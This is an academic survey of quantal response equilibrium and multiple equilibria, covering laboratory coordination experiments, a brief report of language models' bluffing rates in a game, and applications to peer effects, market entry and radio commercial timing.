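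An estimate of λ also depends on the payoffs the researcher puts into the formula. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, had language models play a bluffing game in which each sees a private number from 1 to 6 and claims a number at least as high. They estimated λ at 1.11 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.85 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 0.77 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.62 for DeepSeek V3 and 0.53 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The fitted payoffs differ from those of the game the models played, and a fixed formula supplies each model's beliefs about its opponent, so these are not equilibrium estimates. A constant bluffing rate for each language model predicted new choices at least as well as the quantal response models did. Rewording the instructions also raised GPT-4o-mini's bluffing rate from 8% to about 66%, so its λ can hardly be a stable trait.

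### What a good fit in one game proves

A quantal response equilibrium with unrestricted shocks can match any behaviour in a single game, so Haile and colleagues conclude that a close fit in one game is uninformative unless the researcher has restricted the shocks beforehand.

The logit form limits which shares the model can fit, but how much depends on the game. In the game with advantage 3x − 2, it excludes only shares between one half and two thirds, so a researcher who can choose λ freely could fit five sixths of all possible shares perfectly.

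Haile and colleagues make a similar point about the game from Lieberman's experiment. The table gives Row's payoffs, and Column's are their negatives because the game is zero-sum.

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | 15 | 0 | −2 |
| **A2** | 0 | −15 | −1 |
| **A3** | 1 | 2 | 0 |

A2 has a very low expected payoff for Row if Column chooses B2 even occasionally, so most theories would predict that Row rarely chooses it. In the logit equilibrium, Row chooses A2 about 3% of the time at λ = 0.5 and 2% at λ = 1, while the probability of A1 falls from 31% to 16%. Once A2 is rare, only the split between A1 and A3 is left to explain, and λ can be adjusted to fit that split.

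Goeree and colleagues replied in 2005 with four conditions that do not depend on the logit formula: every action has positive probability, the probabilities change smoothly with payoffs, raising an action's payoff makes it more likely, and better actions are more likely than worse ones. They applied these to a matching pennies game in which Row's advantage from Up is 12p − 2 and Column's advantage from Left is 2 − 4q, where p is the probability of Left and q that of Up. In equilibrium, q must be at least 1/2 and p must lie between 1/6 and 1/2. These ranges cover only 16.7% of the possible combinations of p and q, so data from a single game can contradict the theory. In their 2018 primer, they go further and call the objection irrelevant, because independent and identically distributed shocks, which virtually all applications assume, lead to strong predictions.

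The reply succeeds for matching pennies but helps less with coordination games. In the game with advantage 3x − 2, the four conditions and the logit rule exclude the same range, between one half and two thirds. Data from that game alone cannot show that the logit rule is right, or that λ is above 3.11 rather than below it for some other response function. Both sides agree that comparisons across games are more informative, provided the distribution of shocks is the same in each game.

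### A test with 200 games per person

Hoelzemann and colleagues ran such a comparison with 100 students at the University of Vienna in 2022. Each student played 200 matching pennies games against changing opponents. One of Row's payoffs and one of Column's varied independently over 20 values from 10 to 48, while the other payoffs stayed at 8 or 16. After the session, each student received the earnings from one randomly selected game.

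The researchers tested whether each student responded to expected payoffs in the same way in all of the games. For each student, they estimated a response function with an extra term that applied only to the games with middling payoffs, which made up about half of the total. If the theory holds, this term should be zero. They ran the test both with and without the standard assumptions that utility is linear in money and that errors follow the logit formula.

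| Assumptions | Students for whom the test rejected quantal response |
|---|---|
| Linear utility and logit errors | 70% |
| Only one of the two | about 50% |
| Neither | 30% |

The logit form with linear utility therefore fails for most people, even in a simple game with a unique equilibrium. The flexible version does much better, but a 30% rejection rate is still high. In the researchers' simulations with 200 choices, a nominal 5% test wrongly rejected the theory for about 8% to 13% of players who followed it.

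At the population level, the test rejected quantal response equilibrium under all four combinations of assumptions. But with 10,000 choices in each role, the test can detect even small departures from equilibrium. With flexible errors, the model achieved over 90% of the possible improvement in log-likelihood over random choice, so it described average behaviour quite accurately.

Small and very large estimated errors were more common than the logit formula implies, and moderate ones were rarer. Students also favoured the action at the top of the screen, as if it paid about €3 more than it did.

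### How a wrong response function shifts the critical precision

These departures affect the number of equilibria because each fold or pitchfork depends on the slope of the response curve at a particular point. A λ that fits choices at one payoff difference may imply the wrong slope at another.

Suppose half of a population has a precision of λ = 8 and the other half has λ = 1. Each person follows the logit rule, but no single logit curve fits the population's choices. As in the Vienna data, there are many small errors and some very large ones. If one action pays 1 more than the other, 86.5% of people choose it, and a single logit curve through that point has λ = 1.86. If the difference is only 0.05, the same calculation gives about 4.5.

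The first estimate is too low for a balanced coordination game with a payoff slope of 1.5. In that game, λm is 2.8, below the threshold of 4, so the logit model predicts only an even split. The actual population responds more steeply near indifference and has three equilibria, with 21%, 50% and 79% choosing the first action.

The second estimate errs in the opposite direction in the game with advantage 3x − 2. A precision of 4.5 is well above the critical value of 3.11, so the logit model predicts three equilibria, but the actual population has only one, with about 7% choosing A. The imprecise half of the population makes too many mistakes to sustain coordination on A, even when the precise half makes almost none.

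A preference for the top of the screen also matters. Suppose matching on either action pays €30 and failing to match pays nothing. With these balanced payoffs, the logit model predicts a pitchfork when λm reaches 4. If people act as though the top action paid €3 more, they are indifferent when 45%, not 50%, choose it. The pitchfork then becomes a fold, and the critical precision rises by 37%, even if errors otherwise follow the logit rule.

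## What coordination experiments show about the two regimes

Laboratory experiments can help show whether a game has one logit equilibrium or several at the precision with which people actually choose. If there is only one, separate groups should end up playing similarly, and their play should shift gradually as payoffs change. If there are several stable equilibria, groups facing the same payoffs should settle on different conventions, depending on their early rounds.

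The traveler's dilemma is an example of the first pattern. Two players each name a number from 80 to 200. Both receive the lower number, and the player who named the higher one also pays a penalty to the other. Like the continuous minimum-effort game, it has only one symmetric logit equilibrium. Goeree and Holt report in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* (2001) that average claims in the last three rounds were 195, 186, 119, 138, 85 and 81 for penalties of 5, 10, 20, 25, 50 and 80. Claims fell as the penalty rose, except between 20 and 25. Groups evidently differ somewhat even when theory allows only one outcome, so a small difference between groups is weak evidence of several equilibria.

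### Minimum effort in large groups and in pairs

*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports the best-known coordination experiment. The details here come from *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991). Students played in groups of 14 to 16. Each chose an effort from 1 to 7 and earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times their own effort. Everyone earned $1.30 if all chose 7, and 70 cents if all chose 1.

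Efforts varied widely at first, but by the tenth round 72% of subjects chose an effort of 1. The experimenters then made effort free, and 96% chose 7 by the fifth round. When the cost returned, effort fell again despite the earlier success at high effort, and 84% chose 1 by the fifth round.

This looks like a game with one equilibrium, and at moderate precision it is hard to sustain any other. Raising effort from 6 to 7 costs 10 cents and brings in 20 only if all 14 others (in a group of 15) choose 7. If s is the share choosing 7, a high-effort equilibrium therefore requires approximately

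$$\ln\frac{s}{1-s}=\lambda\,(0.20\,s^{14}-0.10),$$

with λ per dollar. The lowest λ with a solution near s = 1 is about 61, where 99.4% choose 7. A convention on any other effort above 1 needs almost the same precision.

The subjects' late choices suggest a much lower λ. When the group minimum is nearly always 1, each extra unit of effort wastes 10 cents, and under logit choice the share of subjects choosing 1 is about 1 − exp(−0.1λ). A share of 72% implies a λ of about 13 per dollar, and 84% implies about 18.

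The collapse would probably have happened at a λ above 61 too. Even perfectly precise players would prefer 7 to 6 only if more than 95% of the others chose 7, and first-round choices were far more scattered than that. Every group started in the low-effort basin of attraction, so no split could appear, however many equilibria there were.

Van Huyck and colleagues also used the same payoffs with pairs. With two players, an equilibrium in which most players choose 7 requires a λ of only about 24. Efforts drifted without a clear trend when pairs changed every round, but 90% of subjects reached 7 within seven rounds when pairs stayed together. However, people with a fixed partner have a reason to choose high effort now to encourage it later, and the logit equilibrium of a single round leaves this out.

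### Median effort and the first round

The same three researchers published a second experiment in 1991, in which pay depended on the group's median effort. In the main version, nine players each earned a constant plus 10 cents times the median, minus 5 cents times the squared distance between their own effort and the median. Groups started with different medians. With minor exceptions, they converged completely within five or ten rounds, and Crawford reports that each group always converged on its initial median.

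Of the experiments in this section, this one comes closest to the pattern expected with several equilibria, and its payoffs suggest why. A player who chooses one step above or below an established median loses 5 cents. For 95% of players to choose the median, λ must be about 73 per dollar. At that precision, it is very unlikely that enough players will err in the same direction to move the median, so each of the seven effort levels can be a logit equilibrium.

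The argument is partly circular, because the evidence for a high λ is the same agreement that the high λ is meant to explain. It also implies that subjects were several times as precise here as in the minimum-effort game, where efforts, group sizes and rewards were similar. If λ can vary that much between such similar games, an estimate from one is a poor guide to the number of equilibria in the other.

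### Changing the cost of effort

Goeree and Holt (2001) used pairs to avoid the extreme conditions of the large groups, and varied only the cost of effort. Each player chose an integer effort from 110 to 170 once, at a cost of c per unit. Choices concentrated on 170 when c was 0.1 and on low efforts, especially 110, when c was 0.9, although the Nash equilibria are the same at both costs.

A one-shot game cannot show whether groups develop different conventions, but Goeree and Holt's 2005 experiment had repeated rounds. In each of six sessions, ten students played ten rounds with changing partners and chose any effort between 110 and 170, including fractions. In three sessions c was 1/4, and in the other three it was 3/4. The first-round choices were similar under both costs. These were the averages in the last three rounds:

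| Cost | Three session averages | All sessions | Logit equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 151, 166, 159 | 159 | 154 |
| 3/4 | 131, 112, 135 | 126 | 126 |

The predictions use a single λ, fitted to both treatments. Goeree and Holt estimated a noise parameter of 7.4 cents, so λ is 0.135 with payoffs in cents, or 13.5 with payoffs in dollars. The shift with cost matches what one equilibrium should produce, and the logit equilibrium is unique at every λ when effort is continuous. Treating effort as continuous makes little difference at this precision. Even if efforts had to be whole numbers, at c = 1/4 a convention below the top of the range would need a λ of about 14 with payoffs in cents, a hundred times the estimate.

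The sessions nonetheless differ more than the model predicts. With the predicted standard deviation of 12 for individual efforts, the average of ten independent students would have a standard error of only 3.8, even if each student made the same choice in all three rounds. The sessions that averaged 166 and 112 are more than three standard errors from the prediction. In the session that averaged 112, early choices were already unusually low, and Goeree and Holt suggest that subjects became pessimistic about one another. So early rounds can affect later play even in a game with a unique logit equilibrium.

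They also used the estimated λ, without refitting it, to predict play in groups of three. For minimum effort, the predictions were 154 at c = 0.1 and 129 at c = 0.5. Play in the c = 0.5 session was close to the prediction, but everyone in the c = 0.1 session ended up at 170. This outcome doesn't require a second equilibrium, since the unique equilibrium also moves toward 170 as λ rises.

In the median-effort game, each player earned the middle effort minus c times their own effort. The predictions were 150, 140 and 130 for c = 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6. The observed averages were 157 at c = 0.1, 136 and 138 in two sessions at c = 0.4, and 113 at c = 0.6. At c = 0.4, 35 of the 54 late choices were within 10 of the top or bottom of the range.

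Those two clusters can belong to one equilibrium. Extra effort raises the median only if one of the other two players chooses higher effort and the other chooses lower. This has probability 2F(1 − F), where F is the share of players with lower effort. Near the bottom, this probability is too small to justify the cost of extra effort, so some players settle there. In the middle, it is large enough that others raise their effort. Integrating the logit equation, as in the minimum-effort game, shows that there is still only one symmetric equilibrium. Because players within one group can cluster even in a single equilibrium, evidence of several equilibria has to come from differences between groups.

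### Stag hunts with the same best responses

Battalio, Samuelson and Van Huyck (2001), in *Optimization Incentives and Coordination Failure in Laboratory Stag Hunt Games*, varied the cost of a mistake instead. In each of their three games, the risky action pays 45 cents if the other player also takes it and nothing otherwise. It is the better choice only if more than 80% of others take it. The games differ in what the safe action pays. The table also shows the share of risky choices that the logit model predicts with a λ of 13.5 per dollar, borrowed from Goeree and Holt. A dagger marks a value calculated from the payoffs.

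| Safe action against risky, against safe | Payoff slope | Critical λ per dollar† | Risky choices at λ = 13.5† |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35, 40 | 50 cents | 39 | 0.5% |
| 40, 20 | 25 cents | 78 | 8% |
| 42, 12 | 15 cents | 131 | 25% |

All three critical values are far above 13.5, so the model predicts one equilibrium in each game, with fewer risky choices where mistakes cost more. Battalio and colleagues found an effect in this direction. Nash equilibrium cannot explain the effect, because the best responses are the same in all three games.

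The logit model may not be the right explanation either. The safe action's payoffs vary by 5 cents in the first game, 20 in the second and 30 in the third, while the risky action's always vary by 45. So the safe action became less safe as mistakes became cheaper. A follow-up, *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games*, separated the two changes. Changing relative riskiness at constant stakes affected choices sharply, while raising the stakes at constant relative riskiness had no effect on how often people chose each action. Under the logit rule, raising the stakes is equivalent to raising λ, so it should have changed how often they chose each one. The follow-up did confirm an earlier finding that players with more at stake best-respond more often and react more to past play.

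### A safe option that changes coordination

The game that Hilbe used to study duplicated strategies comes from an experiment by Goeree and Holt. Each player gets 90 cents if both choose L and 180 cents if both choose H. If Row chooses L and Column chooses the safe option, Row gets x cents. Goeree and Holt ran the game once with x = 0 and once with x = 400, each time with 50 subjects in 25 pairs.

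With x = 0, 96% of Row players and 84% of Column players chose H, and 80% of pairs coordinated on H. With x = 400, only 64% of Row players chose H. The share of pairs coordinating on H fell to 32%, another 16% coordinated on L, and more than half failed to coordinate.

At low precision, the logit model predicts the direction of the drop. When x is 0, the only equilibrium favours H until precision reaches about 3.8 per dollar, where a pair favouring L appears. When x is 400, the principal branch favours L, and a pair favouring H appears at about 1.7 per dollar. The size of the drop is harder to explain. With x = 400, the observed 64% of Row players choosing H lies between the model's two stable equilibria. Row chooses H less than half the time in the one on the principal branch and at least 73% of the time in the other.

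Level-k reasoning offers an explanation that doesn't involve equilibrium. A level-1 player best-responds to someone who chooses at random, and a level-2 player best-responds to level 1. With x = 0, both levels choose H in both roles. With x = 400, a level-1 Row expects 163 cents from L and 60 from H, and so chooses L, while a level-1 Column still chooses H. A level-2 Row chooses H and a level-2 Column chooses L. A mixture of the two levels therefore produces frequent coordination failures, even with no history and no differences between groups.

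### Estimated and critical precision side by side

The table compares critical values of λ with what is known about λ, in units per dollar. The critical value is the λ at which the high-effort convention becomes possible in the minimum-effort games, or a second pair of equilibria appears in the outside-option games. Daggers mark calculated values.

| Game | Critical λ | Published λ | λ implied by late choices |
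|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum effort, groups of 15 | 61† | none | 13 to 18† |
| Same payoffs, pairs | 24† | none | – |
| Median effort, groups of nine | below 73† | none | about 73 or more† |
| Minimum effort, pairs, continuous choice | none at any λ | 13.5 | – |
| Outside option, x = 0 | 3.8† | none with these results | – |
| Outside option, x = 400 | 1.7† | none with these results | – |

Only one of these games has a published estimate of λ, and that game has no critical value to compare it with. The values of λ implied by late choices are above the critical value in the median-effort game and below it in the minimum-effort game with large groups.

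If λ is also 13.5 in the other games, it is below the threshold for pairs with seven efforts, above both thresholds in the outside-option game, and above the threshold in Romero's experiment. Romero's threshold is low, about 1.8 per dollar at a cost of 0.5, because efforts there were worth dollars rather than cents. But the evidence that λ carries over between games is mixed, so these comparisons are not conclusive.

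Even a precise estimate for the right game can be hard to assign to one regime. In the 2018 primer by Goeree and colleagues, a battle-of-the-sexes game pays 6 to the player who takes the preferred action and 2 to the other if they choose different actions, and nothing if they choose the same one. With λ = 0.4, the model predicts that each player takes the less preferred action about 40% of the time, and the observed share was 37%. If players can condition on their roles, further equilibria appear above λ = 0.53. The λ of 0.4 is below this threshold, but fitting the 37% exactly requires a λ of 0.55, which is above it. A difference of a few percentage points in the data can therefore change the predicted number of equilibria from one to three.

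### Why groups may split anyway

Crawford attributes the results of Van Huyck and colleagues to learning. Players who are unsure what others will do expect them to behave much as they did in earlier rounds, and adjust their own choices accordingly. In a large minimum-effort group, a single low choice makes low effort the best response for everyone, so groups move toward low effort even when they start differently. In a median game, one unusual choice rarely changes the median, so the first median persists.

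When there are several logit equilibria, learning can determine which one a group reaches. Learning is a rival explanation only when the equilibrium is unique. In that case, the effect of the first rounds should fade given enough time, but most sessions in the 2005 experiment may have been too short to show this. Goeree and Holt ran two longer sessions, of twenty rounds. In those, average effort stopped moving toward the ends of the range after six or seven rounds and stayed close to the average in the least extreme short sessions. Two sessions are too few to tell whether effort in the more extreme sessions would eventually have moved back from the ends of the range.

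Differences between people are another possible cause. *M Equilibrium* (Goeree and Louis, 2018) describes a model by Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer in which each player has their own λ and everyone knows how λ varies in the population. In the game with advantage 3x − 2, the mixed population from the previous section, half with λ = 8 and half with λ = 1, has only one equilibrium. But a group in which at least 56% of members have λ = 8 has three. About 38% of groups of ten drawn at random have six or more such members, so even the number of equilibria can differ from group to group. Averaging λ over all subjects would hide this, and estimating it separately for each group requires many more choices per person than most coordination experiments collect.

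### Clusters around a unique equilibrium

Goeree and Louis also show that play can cluster in several places even though the QRE is unique. Their alternative, M equilibrium, restricts only rankings. Given their beliefs, players must choose actions with higher expected payoffs more often, and those beliefs must rank the actions in the same order as the other players' actual choices do. Beliefs may otherwise be wrong, and they may differ between players. An M equilibrium is therefore a region of choices, together with a region of beliefs that support them.

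A variant of an earlier example shows how there can be more of these regions than logit equilibria. Let Row's advantage from the first action be y + 0.1 and Column's be x − 0.8, where x and y are the probabilities that Row and Column choose their first actions. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to choose the first action, and there is one logit equilibrium at every λ. But there are two M equilibria:

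- Row chooses the first action between 50% and 80% of the time, and Column chooses it less than half the time.
- Row chooses the first action more than 80% of the time, and Column chooses it more than half the time.

In both regions, each player favours the better action given what the other does. As λ rises, the unique logit equilibrium moves from the first region to the second, but at any one λ it is in only one of them. Groups in the two regions would look as if they were at two different equilibria.

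Goeree and Louis tested the idea with 3 × 3 games that have one pure Nash equilibrium, a unique QRE prediction and several M equilibria. Players' choices and stated beliefs showed coordination problems that neither Nash equilibrium nor QRE predicts. In another experiment, they used five matching pennies games for which Nash equilibrium, QRE and level-k each predict the same behaviour in every game. But choices and beliefs differed substantially between the games, and beliefs did not match choices in any of them.

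Data are more likely to fit a theory that predicts regions than one that predicts points. In the example above, the two regions cover a quarter of all possible pairs of probabilities. Goeree and Louis answer that the regions shrink quickly as the number of players or actions grows, and that M equilibrium has no parameter to adjust after seeing the data.

Their results make it risky to count clusters of play and treat each one as a logit equilibrium. For the clusters to be logit equilibria, people's average beliefs within each cluster should match what the others there actually do, and one λ should account for the choices in all the clusters. Researchers can check the first condition only if they ask subjects what they expect, as Goeree and Louis did. Van Huyck and colleagues' median groups, which agreed completely on a single effort, probably come closest to meeting it, because after several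 identical rounds subjects had little room for error in their beliefs.

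## Multiple equilibria in models of social interaction and market entry

Economists also apply the equation used for the coordination experiments to much larger groups whose payoffs researchers do not set, such as the pupils at a school deciding whether to smoke. Brock and Durlauf (2001) developed the best-known model of this kind in *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions*.

### A population that likes to conform

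Each person chooses ω = +1 or ω = −1. The choice pays hω + JωM plus a private shock, where M is the average choice that the person expects from everyone else. The number h is a private incentive toward +1, and J is the pull of other people's choices. If the shocks have the logit form with precision β, the average choice is tanh(β(h + JM)). In equilibrium it must equal the average that people expected:

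$$M=\tanh\big(\beta(h+JM)\big).$$

If x is the share choosing +1, then M = 2x − 1 and the advantage of +1 over −1 is 2(h + JM), or 4Jx − 2(J − h). This is the two-action game from earlier sections, with β as the precision λ, a payoff slope of m = 4J and an indifference share of θ = 1/2 − h/(2J). The requirement λm > 4 becomes λJ > 1. Wang treats quantal response and population choice as one fixed-point problem. Konno and Ioannides (2018), in *Exact Solution of Spatial and Network Logit Games*, show a similar correspondence for games between neighbours.

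A large private incentive can leave only one equilibrium even when the social pull is strong. Suppose λJ = 2. The two sides of the equation have equal slopes where λJ(1 − M²) = 1, which gives M = ±0.707. M = −0.707 also solves the equation when λh = artanh(−0.707) + 1.414 = 0.533. There are therefore three equilibria when λh lies between −0.533 and 0.533, and one outside that range. The table gives the share choosing +1 in each equilibrium.

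| λh | Low equilibrium | Middle equilibrium | High equilibrium | Share if people ignored one another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1% | 50% | 97.9% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 4.6% | 34.5% | 98.9% | 64.6% |
| 0.5 | 9.9% | 20.7% | 99.3% | 73.1% |
| 0.6 | – | – | 99.4% | 76.9% |

At λh = 0.3, nearly two thirds of people would choose +1 if left to themselves, but conformity can keep the share below 5%.

People in real populations also have different private incentives, so the right side of the equation becomes an average over them. This can raise the number of equilibria above three. Suppose λh is 1 for half of the population and −1 for the other half, and λJ is 2.2. There are then five equilibria. The three stable ones have 8%, 50% and 92% of people choosing +1. At the 50% equilibrium, most people follow their own inclination. If everyone had h = 0 instead, the even split would be unstable.

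### Smoking and truancy in schools

A survey of pupils records their choices but not their payoffs, so a researcher can estimate only the products λh and λJ, not λ itself. These products are enough to determine the number of equilibria.

Bisin, Moro and Topa (2011), in *The Empirical Content of Models with Multiple Equilibria*, estimated extended versions of Brock and Durlauf's model using data on teenage smoking, which differs greatly between schools. At their estimates, multiple equilibria are pervasive, and equilibrium selection accounts for about 15% of the smoking they observed. They also found, to their surprise, that interactions between students reduce smoking by about 70% relative to the model's prediction without interactions.

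The table above shows how conformity can do this. Let +1 stand for smoking and set λh to −0.3, which swaps the roles of the two actions. About 35% of pupils would smoke if they ignored one another. In one stable equilibrium, only 1% smoke, because most of the other pupils don't. In the other equilibrium, 95% smoke. The same degree of conformity can therefore reduce smoking in one school and increase it in another.

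Differences between schools could also have causes other than imitation, such as a nearby shop that sells cigarettes to minors. In *A discrete choice model with social interactions*, Soetevent and Kooreman studied about 8,000 teenagers in almost 500 classes. They found strong interactions for truancy, somewhat weaker ones for smoking and for owning a mobile phone or moped, and none for behaviour with little connection to school. This offers some reassurance, because if shared backgrounds explained everything, one would expect classmates to resemble each other in behaviour with little connection to school too. But a cause specific to the school, such as lax supervision, could still explain the result for truancy.

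### Market entry with private costs

Firms deciding whether to enter a market face the opposite kind of interaction, since each prefers to enter when its rival stays out. Suppose a firm earns a on average if it enters alone and a − δ if its rival enters too, and nothing if it stays out. Each firm also has a cost advantage or disadvantage that only it knows. If these private terms have the logit form, firm 1 enters with probability

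$$p_1=\frac{1}{1+\exp[-\lambda(a-\delta p_2)]},$$

and firm 2's probability satisfies the same equation with the labels exchanged. This is a logit QRE of an anti-coordination game with two roles and a payoff slope of −δ, so there can be several equilibria only if λδ exceeds 4.

With λa = 3 and λδ = 6, there are three equilibria. In one, each firm enters half the time. In the other two, one firm enters 93% of the time and its rival 7%. Which equilibrium occurs matters to customers as well as to the firms, because the probability that exactly one firm serves the market is 50% in the symmetric equilibrium and 87% in the others.

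The model has the same equations as a quantal response equilibrium, but its firms do not make mistakes. Each firm knows its own costs and takes the action with the higher expected profit. The outcome looks random only to people who cannot see those costs, including the rival. McKelvey and Palfrey's equivalence between quantal response and games with private disturbances covers both readings of the equations, as mistakes or as private information. The two readings have different implications, but choice frequencies alone are not enough to distinguish them.

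The meaning of λ depends on whether the shocks are mistakes or private costs. If they are mistakes, players may become more precise with experience, which was the argument for expecting people to move along the principal branch. If they are private costs, λ reflects how much costs vary between firms, and there is no reason to expect experience to change that. But a growing market can still pass a critical precision even if firms decide exactly as before, because doubling average profits while the spread of private costs stays the same has the same effect on the equilibria as doubling λ.

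Welfare also depends on whether entry varies because of mistakes or private costs. Suppose entry pays zero on average and a firm enters half the time. If it enters by mistake, it earns zero on average. If it enters when its private costs are low, it earns ln 2/λ on average, or about 0.69 when λ is 1. An analyst who mistook private costs for errors would miss this gain and might recommend that a regulator correct decisions that were right.

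### When radio stations play their commercials

Advertisers would like radio stations to play commercials at the same time, because listeners who change station to avoid an advertisement then find another one. Stations may not want this, since a station that plays music while its rivals play commercials could pick up their listeners. Sweeting (2009), in *The Strategic Timing of Radio Commercials*, estimated a timing game with private shocks and found that stations do want to play their commercials at the same time, although their coordination is far from perfect.

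Multiple equilibria usually make estimation harder, but Sweeting used them to identify the stations' incentives. A simplified version with two possible times shows how. Let x be the share of stations choosing the earlier time, and mx − c their payoff advantage from doing so. If x is 50% in every market, any value of m fits the data as long as c = m/2, so we can't tell how much stations care about one another's choices.

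Now suppose x is 60% in some markets and 40% in others, and the payoffs are the same everywhere. The log odds are 0.405 in the first group and −0.405 in the second. The equilibrium equation must hold in both, so

$$0.405=\lambda(0.6m-c),\qquad -0.405=\lambda(0.4m-c).$$

A second equilibrium gives a second equation, which lets us find the strength of the interaction. Subtracting one equation from the other gives λm = 4.05. The clustering in this example is weak because λm is only just past the pitchfork at 4.

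The argument assumes that markets with different habits have the same payoffs. If stations in one city all avoid the time of a popular local traffic report, they will cluster without wanting to coordinate.

*Inference of Signs of Interaction Effects in Simultaneous Games With Incomplete Information* (de Paula and Tang, 2012) gives a related test that does not require the logit formula. The test assumes that players' private shocks are independent given what the researcher can observe. Players' choices are then independent within a single equilibrium, but correlated if the data mix several equilibria. The correlation is positive if players want to match, because their choice probabilities rise and fall together from one equilibrium to the next, and negative if they want to differ, as two potential entrants do. Researchers can therefore infer the sign of the interaction from the sign of the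 correlation, and any correlation is evidence of more than one equilibrium.

Weak clustering makes the correlation hard to detect. If half of the markets are at 60% and half at 40%, two stations both choose the earlier time in 26% of cases, against 25% if their choices were independent. That difference would reach two standard errors with about 2,500 independent observations. The test also requires the shocks to be private, because if stations could see one another's shocks, their choices would be correlated even in a single equilibrium. De Paula and Tang applied the test to radio commercials, and the results support Sweeting's findings about rush hours and smaller markets.

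### Two-step estimation and its weak point

Most empirical work on entry uses a version of the observed-payoff method described for laboratory data. The researcher first estimates how often each firm enters under given market conditions, then fits the payoffs, using those frequencies as the firms' beliefs about each other. The first step usually pools many markets. If those markets are in different equilibria, the method fails, as it does for pooled laboratory groups.

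The entry game with λa = 3 and λδ = 6 illustrates how large the error can be. Suppose each firm is the likelier entrant in half of the markets, and in some markets firm 2 has a known cost advantage that raises its λa to 3.6. This advantage changes firm 2's behaviour without directly affecting firm 1's profits, so the researcher can attribute any change in firm 1's choices to its response to firm 2.

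| Markets | Equilibrium | Firm 1 enters | Firm 2 enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal costs | firm 1 likelier | 92.9% | 7.1% |
| Equal costs | firm 2 likelier | 7.1% | 92.9% |
| Equal costs | pooled | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Firm 2 cheaper | firm 1 likelier | 89.2% | 14.8% |
| Firm 2 cheaper | firm 2 likelier | 5.9% | 96.3% |
| Firm 2 cheaper | pooled | 47.5% | 55.5% |

In the pooled data, firm 2's entry rate rises by 5.5 percentage points and firm 1's log odds fall by 0.098. Dividing the second change by the first gives an estimate of about 1.8 for λδ, less than a third of the true value. Because this is well below 4, the researcher would conclude that the game has only one equilibrium. Pooling markets in different equilibria has masked the strong interaction that makes multiple equilibria possible. Using only the markets where firm 1 is more likely to enter would give the correct value of 6.

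In this example, de Paula and Tang's test would easily reveal the problem. In the markets with equal costs, both firms enter only 6.6% of the time, although their pooled entry rates imply 25%. *Identification and estimation of incomplete information games with multiple equilibria* (Xiao, 2018) addresses the problem with a two-step estimator that allows for several equilibria in the data. Since players choose independently within an equilibrium, each player's action is separate evidence of which equilibrium their market is in.

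### A search through 100 million entry games

Firms in a real market can leave, return and wait for a rival to give up, but an entry game with one decision per firm omits these important features. *Multiplicity and Uniqueness of Equilibria in Continuous-Time Dynamic Discrete Games* (Blevins and Jeong, 2026) studied how often a dynamic version has several equilibria. Two identical firms get opportunities to enter or leave a market at random moments, almost never at the same time. An active firm earns a steady profit, which is lower when its rival is also active. A firm pays a cost to enter and receives a scrap value when it leaves. At each opportunity it also receives private logit shocks, and its choice depends only on these shocks and on which firms are active.

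The payoffs in the logit rule now include the value of being in or out of the market in the future. That value depends on the rival's later choices, which depend on the rival's own future value. An equilibrium is a fixed point of this loop.

Blevins and Jeong fixed the precision at 1, so that payoffs are in units of the shocks, and drew 100 million evenly spread combinations of the other parameters. The monopoly profit, the loss from competition, the entry cost and the scrap value each ranged from 0 to 5, the discount rate from 1% to 50% a year, and the rate of opportunities from 0.001 to 5 a year. For each combination, they ran an equation solver from 5,000 starting points and kept searching if the result looked incomplete, for instance if they had found an even number of equilibria.

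The solver found a single equilibrium for 96.69% of the combinations and three for 3.30%. It found five in fewer than 2,000 of the 100 million combinations and seven in a dozen. For one combination it found none, although at least one must exist. The solver may miss some equilibria even with 5,000 starting points, so the true share of combinations with a single equilibrium may be slightly lower.

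These percentages describe the sampled ranges, not actual markets, and firms are very impatient in most of the sample. Blevins and Jeong also looked at a more realistic region, where two active firms would lose money, the discount rate is at most 5%, and firms get at least one opportunity every ten years. In this region, 16% of combinations have several equilibria. It makes up only about 4% of the sample but contains roughly a fifth of the cases with multiple equilibria.

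Multiple equilibria are most common when the market is slightly too small to support both firms. Each firm then wants to stay only if it expects the other to leave, whereas both tend to be active when both can make money. High entry costs and low scrap values strengthen this effect because they make an active firm less likely to leave. Patience also matters because small differences in annual profit add up to large differences in value. At a discount rate of 5%, losing 1 a year forever is equivalent to losing 20 today, which is large compared with the shocks.

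The rate of opportunities has its greatest effect at intermediate values. Blevins and Jeong explain this with a theorem for the case in which firms recover their whole entry cost when they leave. Let d be the annual loss from competition, ρ the discount rate and s the number of opportunities per firm per year. The equilibrium is unique if

$$\frac{s\,d}{(\rho+s)(\rho+2s)}<1.84.$$

The limit for the corresponding one-shot game is 4. With d = 4 and ρ = 0.05, the left side is 1.5 when a firm has one opportunity to move every thousand years, 13.7 at about one every 28 years, 1.9 at one a year and 1.0 at two a year. The rival's reactions lie too far in the future to matter when opportunities are very rare. When they are very frequent, a firm's presence today is a poor guide to whether it will still be there soon, so it does not deter the rival.

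### Finding the wrong equilibrium

In 99.49% of the cases with several equilibria, Blevins and Jeong found the same pattern as in Hawk–Dove, with one unstable equilibrium in which the firms behave alike and two stable equilibria that mirror each other. The stable equilibria have the same average number of active firms but differ in which firm is active. In the median case, firm 1's share of time in the market differs between them by 81 percentage points.

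Blevins and Jeong also simulated data from one of the stable equilibria, with 200 markets observed for 25 years each, and tried to recover the payoffs. A full-solution estimator, which solves for an equilibrium at each trial value of the parameters, picked the wrong equilibrium in all 500 repetitions. The true monopoly profit and entry cost were both 2, but it underestimated the profit by 0.90 and overestimated the cost by 0.88. The solver could only reach the unstable equilibrium because it started from a guess that treated the firms alike, and each step of Newton's method preserves that symmetry.

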